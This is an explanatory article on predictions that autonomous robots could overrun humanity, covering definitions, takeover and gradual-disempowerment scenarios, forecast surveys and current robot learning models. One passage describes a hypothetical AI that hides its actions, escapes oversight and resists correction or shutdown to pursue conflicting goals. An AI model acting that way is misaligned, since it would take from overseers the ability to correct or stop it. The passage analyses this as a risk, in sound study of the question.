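# Could autonomous robots overrun humanity? The predictions and the case against them

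## What exactly is being predicted?

In predictions that autonomous robots will overrun humanity, machines become able to act without people, displace people from control of the world, and leave them no way to reverse it. Some roboticists and AI researchers have made such forecasts since the 1980s. Others in the same fields find them implausible, or expect the law to stop the development before it becomes dangerous. Researchers disagree partly about facts and partly about words, because "robot", "autonomous" and "control" all have several meanings and the prediction has more than one version.

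### Robots, automation and autonomy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whatever its shape. Driverless cars and vacuum cleaners that map a living room are robots, but chatbots are not. The international standards organisation, ISO (2021), defines a robot more technically as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion ...". It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and the current state, without human intervention. ISO therefore classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Everyday usage is looser, and calling the arm a robot does no harm as long as it is clear who is steering. Such steering is called teleoperation, whether the person drives the machine throughout or takes over only when it gets stuck.

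Much factory automation has very little autonomy. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) puts a factory arm that assembles parts by a fixed sequence of motions at the bottom of a six-level scale. The arm carries on even if a part is missing or out of place. Driverless trucks that follow markers along a set path have little more autonomy. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) compiles its statistics using ISO's definition of an industrial robot, roughly a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes. An arm can meet that definition while making almost no choices of its own, so a rising count of industrial robots is weak evidence that machines that choose their own actions are becoming more common.

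Embodied AI means AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world through a machine body. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it at the intersection of two older technologies: classical robots, which have bodies but little capacity to reason, and software agents, which can reason but have no bodies. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics, but they consider the difference real because a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory is hard to test with methods meant for machines that do not change.

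### One errand at three levels

In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the research group Grid Robotics follows a robot through the household errand of finding the red cup and bringing it to the dining table.

At low autonomy, a programmer has stored the whole route. The machine drives to the shelf, closes its gripper at a set height, drives to the table and opens the gripper. This works as long as the cup is exactly where the programmer expected it. If someone has moved the cup, the gripper closes on nothing and the machine completes the trip without it.

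A robot at a middle level gets only a person's request and chooses how to carry it out. Its software divides the job into locating, grasping, carrying and placing, and checks the result of each stage before starting the next. In Grid Robotics' example, the user changes their mind halfway and asks for the blue cup. The system has to halt the first grasp and confirm that the arm has stopped before it starts on the blue cup. The grasping routine then reports success, although the wrist camera shows the blue cup still on the shelf. The system traces the miss to a grasp point hidden behind the handle, looks at the cup from another side and tries a different grip.

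A highly autonomous robot would notice that the breakfast table was a cup short and fetch one without being asked, because a person had already given it breakfast as a standing job. Standing roles are the highest level of autonomy on Grid Robotics' scale, above single movements, tasks and workflows. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey on household robots, offered people a robot of roughly this kind, able to start some chores without a command, alongside three alternatives: one that learns from its owner's demonstrations, one that a hired professional drives remotely, and one that the owner drives. Someone who saw only the cup arriving on the table could not tell which of the four had brought it.

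Even the top level of autonomy does not imply that a machine has purposes of its own. Mirsky's example of full autonomy is a digital agronomist that plans planting, irrigation and harvest, directs the farm machinery and revises its long-term strategy, all without human oversight. It still pursues the farming mission its makers gave it, and Mirsky treats rejecting that mission as a further step. A forecaster who argues that robots will turn against us because they will work unsupervised is therefore adding a premise that needs its own evidence.

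### Losing control and being overrun

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no clear and usable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher threshold, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In both cases, people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that matter to them.

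*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people rather than machines, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. On this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no machine gains it. Control is also relative, so one group may have it while another has lost it.

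Being overrun goes further than losing control. It means that machines displace people from control of the world, by force or by gradual replacement, and that people cannot undo it. If one city's delivery robots stopped obeying their operator, that would only be a loss of control. If faulty AI systems wrecked the food supply, people would have lost control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, but nothing would have taken their place. A robot army that obeys its general would be a disaster for the general's enemies, but it would not count as overrunning humanity because a human would still command it.

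### Three versions

Researchers who take the danger seriously rarely predict the kind of violent uprising familiar from fiction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured servants revolt and kill most of humanity, and later films such as *The Terminator* (1984) also show machines at war with people. The machines in these stories usually have humanlike bodies and human motives, such as resentment or fear.

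Many of them defend a second prediction, that AI software will take over and use robots as tools. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) critiques scenarios in which people lose power gradually, and contrasts them with the sudden takeover expected by writers from Yudkowsky in 2008 to Bengio and colleagues in 2026. In a software takeover, a capable system has goals that conflict with what people intend. It conceals what it is doing, escapes oversight and gathers the means to resist because people might otherwise defeat those goals by correcting it or switching it off, not because it hates them. It may use robots to act in the physical world, along with hacked computers, money and people it has persuaded or paid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to losing control of an AI system, including its ability to deceive, persuade, evade oversight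 and copy itself to new hardware. None of the seven requires a body, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a takeover would not need robots.

In the third version, people lose control gradually rather than in a single takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour around 60%. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers. If machines became cheaper or better at one job after another, companies that insisted on human staff and oversight would lose ground to those that didn't. Wages would shrink as a source of income, so human customers would have less influence.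 A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues separate a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from a harsher one, in which machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. They describe people at the end of the process as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a related distinction between "active" loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human control, and "passive" loss, where people delegate decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to supervise. Gradual replacement is mostly passive, with robots doing the physical part of the work.

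### The conditions

For the prediction to come true in its fullest form, five things have to hold.

1. Robots can do most physical work, including work in places that nobody has arranged for them.
2. Machines can build, power and repair more machines without people.
3. Machines pursue ends that go against human wishes, and continue when people object.
4. Machines have enough power to prevail over people who resist.
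5. Laws, makers and operators fail to stop any of this in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a shorter list for software: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The longer list is necessary because robots are physical. An AI system can replicate by copying files to another server, but building another robot takes a factory, which needs mines, electricity and spare parts.

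The versions do not depend on these conditions equally.

| Condition | Violent uprising | Takeover by software | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do most physical work | Yes, to fight and to keep the fighters supplied | Only to manage without people afterwards | For the final stage |
| Production and repair without people | Yes, for any long war | Only to manage without people afterwards | For the final stage |
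| Ends against human wishes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power to prevail | Yes, as armed force | Yes, in any form | A competitive advantage is enough |
| Laws, makers and operators fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If robots could never maintain themselves (the second row), a robot army would wear out and the uprising would fail, even if it won its first battles. Čapek saw this problem and had his robots kill the people who know how to make more robots. A software takeover could still last for a while if pay or threats kept human technicians working. Gradual replacement would slow down and perhaps stop before it was complete, because people whose labour was still indispensable would keep some bargaining power.

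If someone proved that machines will never pursue goals their makers did not intend, that would rule out the uprising and the usual form of the software takeover. A person could still deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, a possibility that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. The proof would not affect the prediction of gradual replacement, because Kulveit and colleagues assume no coordinated bid for power by machines, and every robot in their scenario could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

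Jedlička's main objection, which applies only to the gradual version, is that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only reinforce the decline, Jedlička argues, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, which weakens resistance where it would have to form. Jedlička uses the historical parallels as illustrations, and they make resistance likely but don't show that it would succeed. They also offer no reassurance about a sudden takeover, which might be over before anyone had organised. Even so, Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to set off major social conflict.

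The likelihood of the prediction depends heavily on which version is meant. If, to use invented numbers, each of the five conditions had an even chance and all were independent, the chance that all five held would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. A version that needed only three of them would have a 1 in 8 chance. Real conditions are not independent, however. Robots good enough to do most physical work would also make factories without people more likely, so multiplying the separate chances gives too low a figure. Rejecting the prediction as a whole also requires refuting all three versions, and an argument that rules out the war in *The Terminator* may not apply to the other two.

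The only thing every version requires is that laws, makers and operators fail. In an uprising or a software takeover, safety rules and human oversight fail to detect or contain a dangerous system. Gradual replacement can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few comparable costs, so existing law may even favour AI over human workers. Perlo and colleagues judge present rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom insufficient for embodied AI, but they propose mandatory testing and certification, which assumes that law can still catch up.

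The main dispute is about that last possibility. One side expects the law to constrain the development of autonomous machines before they can displace anyone, while the other expects it to fail or to come after the machines are already in place.

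## Who has forecast this, and how far can such forecasts be trusted?

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* depicts a robot revolt, but he did not argue that one would really happen. Others later defended the idea as a forecast, often with dates, and the best known of them worked in robotics and computing.

### Four early forecasters

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and detailed forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, which picks out edges and movement in an image, because engineers had already programmed computers to do the same. He estimated the computing power needed for the retina's job, scaled it up to the whole brain, and got about ten trillion operations per second. He then projected that if the price of computing kept falling as it long had, a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 machine would by 2030. He expected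 robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

In *Robot* (1998), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and predicted that robots would have roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. He expected gradual replacement rather than war. Firms staffed by robots would undersell firms that employed people, and for a time people would live on the robot firms' wealth and control those firms through legislation. Eventually the machines would outgrow that control, and Moravec welcomed them as humanity's descendants.

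Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 did so around 2017, well before 2030. The robots, however, came later than he forecast. He expected lizard-level machines to vacuum, dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish by 2010. By then people had bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but no shop sold a machine that did the other chores too. In 1988 Moravec himself had observed that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they acquire a one-year-old's ability to see and move, which roboticists now call Moravec's paradox. Yet in his timetable he still assumed that robots would gain these physical skills once they had enough computing power.

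Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was gloomier. He argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines will become more intelligent than people and that a takeover is then all but inevitable. In his account, economic incentives push firms to automate, and arms races push armies to give their robots more autonomy. Machines that developed a "will to survive" by modifying themselves would resist anyone who tried to switch them off, and humanity would become "merely an insignificant historical dot". According to the publisher's description of the book, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would exceed human intelligence in ten to fifty years.

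No robot of 2002 could do what a cat does, so the five-year claim failed on any ordinary reading. The longer claim runs to 2047 and is hard to prove wrong because its range covers four decades. Reviewers at the time objected more to the reasoning. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, pointed to a passage in which Warwick described the chess computer Deep Blue as deliberately letting Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Durant thought computers were expressions of human power, because "we use the machines; they don't use us". To get from intelligence to dominance, Warwick needs a reason for machines to want dominance, and the Deep Blue story suggests that he supplied one by attributing human motives to them.

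In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves and spread, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought these technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and the budget of a large government. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species. Computing power looks roughly on course to meet his forecast, at least for specialised AI chips doing low-precision arithmetic, but there is no sign of robots that reproduce. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision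 for predicting how technology would develop without considering how societies respond to it.

Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", godlike machine intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would be willing to kill to stop it. He argued that a war between them, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, could kill billions of people. Machines need not take part in this war, so even if it happened as he predicted, it would not by itself mean that robots had overrun humanity. The war forecast can't be checked yet, but a shorter-term forecast about his own work failed. In the mid-1990s he announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The project ended well short of that and never produced the working robot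 kitten that the brain was supposed to control.

The four agreed that machines would surpass people within a few decades but disagreed about nearly everything that would follow. The only predictions whose dates have passed are about what machines can do. Moravec's prediction about chores, Warwick's about a cat and de Garis's about a brain were all too early, but these failures don't show whether a machine that reached human level would displace anyone.

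### The record of AI predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those still open.

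Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into when expertise works. Weather forecasters and chess players get quick, clear feedback and improve. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no feedback until it is too late to learn from it, and very few people grade their own predictions in public, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does with his dated ones. A specialist's confident date therefore carries little information. But a run of premature predictions doesn't show that the event will never happen, because we would see the same run if it were going to happen late.

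Surveys are easier to check because they put fixed questions to many people. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and she describes the method in the group's *FAQ*. Some forecasts from the 2016 survey can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay around 2026, and language models were producing passable ones by the end of 2022. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in the early 2020s, but none could by then. These are only two forecasts, but they were too pessimistic about writing and too optimistic about laundry, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

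Some recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress on purely mental tasks. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests) had expected this around 2035, and AI specialists around 2030.

In the institute's more recent survey, an AI came close to the experts' year-end forecast before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*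 (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with nearly eight months of the forecast period left.

The failure of old predictions of human-level AI is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress in software now, though it is still a fair reason to be cautious about predicted dates for robots.

### When AGI arrives

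Most current forecasts that give a date are for when AI will reach a certain capability, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something similar. Definitions differ enough to change the predicted date by decades.

AI Impacts surveys researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The newest round, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The researchers gave even odds of reaching that point by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

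The same survey included a second version of the question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the even-odds year was 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a gap of 69 years in the 2023 round, from 2047 to 2116. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a plumber, while "task" makes them picture something on a screen. Citing only the 2042 date leaves out the much later forecast that the same survey produced.

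The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more narrowly, as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts' median was 80%. If it does happen, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume that AGI does arrive, the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, half of their 80%.

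This definition leaves out physical work. An AI system could meet it while robots still could not clear a table, so the 2050 date is not evidence that robots will do most physical work by then. How fast robots might multiply once AGI exists is a separate forecast with its own assumptions.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive also doesn't imply whether it will be catastrophic. Someone can consistently expect AGI in 2035 and no catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

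### How likely disaster is

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the surveyed outcome closest to being overrun. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording. In 2023, 1,321 people answered, and their median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the round published in 2026.

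The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. People asked for a small probability tend to pick round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%, and the doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed. Individual answers varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

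Critics suspect that worried researchers answer such surveys more often than relaxed ones. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023, which leaves room for such a bias. AI Impacts has tried to limit it by keeping risk out of the invitation, paying respondents and sending reminders. Grace's best evidence against this bias comes from the 2023 respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so activists cannot have produced that figure. Less reassuringly, this also means that people who had hardly considered the matter gave the same answer as everyone else. Grace treats the numbers as rough estimates whose main use is to disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

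The survey probably also underweights the people closest to the most capable systems, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its addresses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, says that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists about what the field can achieve.

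Self-selection can greatly distort survey results when nobody controls for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best-documented test of whether debate can bring such estimates closer together. Over several months, superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade one another. The tournament used stricter definitions than AI Impacts does. A catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

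| Event caused by AI, by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI specialists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

When the tournament ended, the two groups still differed by a factor of about six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. Part of the gap may come from recruitment, since 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had the better record on ordinary political and economic questions over a year or two. But nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, and both groups expected the mathematics gold medal years later than it came, with the superforecasters further off. The superforecasters' low figures deserve some weight, but less than their reputation for accuracy would suggest.

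The institute also found that estimates from members of the public depended heavily on the answer format. Asked for a percentage, people gave a median of about 5% for extinction from AI. When the form instead asked for odds of one in some number and listed rare events such as death by lightning for comparison, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may not shift as much, but an answer of 5% from anyone may mean little more than that they think extinction is unlikely but possible.

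Definitions of disaster vary as much as definitions of AGI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in three rounds in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. These odds sound far worse than the forecasts above partly because the study counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* again sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's people, which would exclude a loss of control that killed no one. Of the definitions here, only AI Impacts' would count the gradual version of the prediction, in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

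Well-known individuals have also given figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and around 20% from Elon Musk, while Yann LeCun considers the outcome much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, says 10 to 20% but adds that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement may reflect knowledge of current systems that a survey from December 2024 could not capture, but he also chose the field because the danger worried him.

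The American public is more alarmed than the median researcher, as far as the two can be compared. In October 2025 the pollster YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The share was 63% for AI advancing beyond human control. In September 2026, after a series of public warnings from AI company staff, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as the news agency Anadolu reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Respondents chose from verbal categories, so someone who picked "somewhat likely" may have had 10% or 60% in mind. The polls are weak evidence of what machines will do, but they are good evidence of public mood,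 which matters for whether governments act.

Researchers also express different fears when they can choose the subject themselves. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey worried more about false information (83% found it a substantial or extreme concern) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). These answers are compatible, because researchers can take one risk seriously and still worry more about another.

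None of these disaster questions mentions robots. AI Impacts does ask when robots will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, and the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a recent wave of its panel to robotics. A 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment from "AI advances" includes engineered diseases, hacked infrastructure and economic displacement, whether or not robots are involved. Robots' share of that risk is unknown, and nobody can calculate it from the published totals.

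### A forecast built from conditions

Unlike a survey answer, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains the reasoning behind its estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, split one route to disaster into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. The AI systems he considered outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

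Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the multiplication does not treat the conditions as independent.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Chance, if the rows above hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
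| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so the last row is a moral judgement. The row before it, at 5.4%, comes closest to the probability of being overrun, but it covers only cases in which AI systems actively seek power. Carlsmith explicitly excludes disasters in which AI merely empowers the wrong people. He mentions armed drones and robots as one means among many, and he thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. His figure is therefore mainly an estimate of the risk of takeover by software.

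In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not include new values for the six rows.

It takes little to move the result. Suppose a reader thinks the systems are nearly certain to be feasible by 2070, at 90% instead of 65%, and that making them safe is harder than Carlsmith assumed, at 70% instead of 40%. With everything else unchanged the product is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 12.4%.

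A more sceptical reader might put the same two rows at 40% and 15%, which gives 1.2%. Both readers' estimates are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of ten. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his results ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits his central estimate moves between 1 and 10% with his mood.

One objection to long chains of premises is that they make almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to assign 95% or 99% to a claim about the future, so every added premise lowers the final probability. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned systems were already doing a trillion dollars of damage, 40% for the next step might seem far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician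 Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for the Republican nomination, which Donald Trump went on to win. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave each about 50%, and arrived at roughly 2%.

The effect can be large in Carlsmith's case. If his probabilities for the first five premises were each ten percentage points too low, his estimate should have been 12%, not 5%. He also concedes that his figure is a lower bound even for AI that seeks power before 2070, because the conclusion can come true when a premise fails. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

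Using fewer premises does not necessarily fix this, because people answering a single question such as "Will AI disempower humanity?" may overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith made a second estimate using three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. His numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but the second estimate adds little independent support because he was already used to the longer version.

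The other objection is that all six inputs are guesses, so their product is also a guess. The 40% for permanent disempowerment is not based on an observed frequency, as an insurer's estimate of house fires is. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He calls the estimate highly unstable, notes that the people he discusses it with are "heavily" selected for being worried, and generally suspects that very specific visions of the future tend to be wrong. "I don't know" is a reasonable answer for several of the inputs, but a government deciding whether to regulate has to act on some view of them, even if it never states one.

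The breakdown is most useful for showing where two people disagree. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the fourth premise include regulation, market pressure and the public reaction to earlier, smaller failures. Someone who trusts these restraints more than he does might give that premise 10% instead of 65%, and the product would fall to 0.8% even if they agreed with him about what machines will be able to do.

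## How much can robots do without people today?

Robots already do a lot of physical work without help, mostly in places that people have arranged for them, such as car factories. But the first condition of the prediction is that robots can do most physical work, including in kitchens, hospitals and building sites that nobody has rearranged for them. The robots that come closest run on vision-language-action models, which are AI models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

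### From a picture to a movement

In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, the first model to be called a vision-language-action model. It started as a language model that could also interpret images. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The model took the instruction and one picture from the robot's camera and produced eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of them gave a target position for the gripper, three gave its angle, and one set how far to open or close it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the model produced eight new numbers. A task like this could take dozens of rounds.

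The model learned to move the arm from recordings that did not include Taylor Swift. It could recognise her because it had trained earlier on material from the internet, and it combined the two kinds of knowledge.

Newer models use the same principle but take more inputs and produce smoother motion. A well-documented one is π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that five former Google roboticists co-founded. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *π0.7*. Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen.

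1. A planning model picks the next short step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, with the gripper on the handle. The picture settles details that the words leave open, such as where to grip.
3. The main model takes in the step, the picture, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds.
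4. A smaller network attached to the main model starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
5. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new set from fresh images.

Nobody programs the route to the fridge. The model has learned from recordings of robots at work, and training adjusts its internal settings, θ, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

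maximise the average of log π_θ(a | o, C)

The model learns to imitate. In the formula, *a* is the next set of movements, *o* is the camera and joint readings from just before, and *C* is the instruction with any other context.

A robot that learns by imitation copies clumsy examples as readily as good ones. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled their recordings for speed, mistakes, and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. When they run the robot, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. A version trained without the labels did worse on every task they compared.

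### Where the examples come from

Language models could train on text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording robot movements on that scale. Lee reports that Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots to collect training data for RT-2. Over 17 months, workers remotely guided the robots through more than 130,000 tasks, such as picking up objects and opening drawers.

Ai and colleagues used a wider mix of data. It included teleoperated demonstrations from laboratories and real homes, recordings of earlier models at work (including their failures), moments when a person stepped in to correct a robot, first-person video of people doing tasks, and ordinary images and text from the web.

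Such video is much cheaper to gather than teleoperated demonstrations, and some companies are relying heavily on it. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of it, or about 170 years of a person's waking life. That figure comes from the company's press release and measures the amount of training data, not what the robot can do. Video also shows how hands move but not how hard they press.

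### Why long tasks fail

Small failure rates add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of finishing the whole task is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%.

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to succeed at about 99.95% of steps. Correcting mistakes helps a great deal. A robot that fails at 2% of steps but fixes half of those failures finishes 82% of the time.

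Real errors are not independent. Some kitchens are harder than others, so errors tend to cluster in the same attempts, and more attempts are error-free than the calculation suggests. Imitation learning has an opposing effect, because one error can make another more likely. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the robot may end up in a position that the skilled teleoperators rarely got into, which leaves the model few examples to copy. Recordings of failures and human corrections are valuable partly because they show such positions and how to get out of them.

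### What the best robots managed in 2026

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. Each test required the robot to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. They report a high success rate, well above that of Physical Intelligence's earlier models. As recently as April 2025, the company wrote that impressive robot demonstrations usually took place where the developers had collected their data, or somewhere very similar. Working in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore progress, but the robot is still far from being able to run a kitchen on its own.

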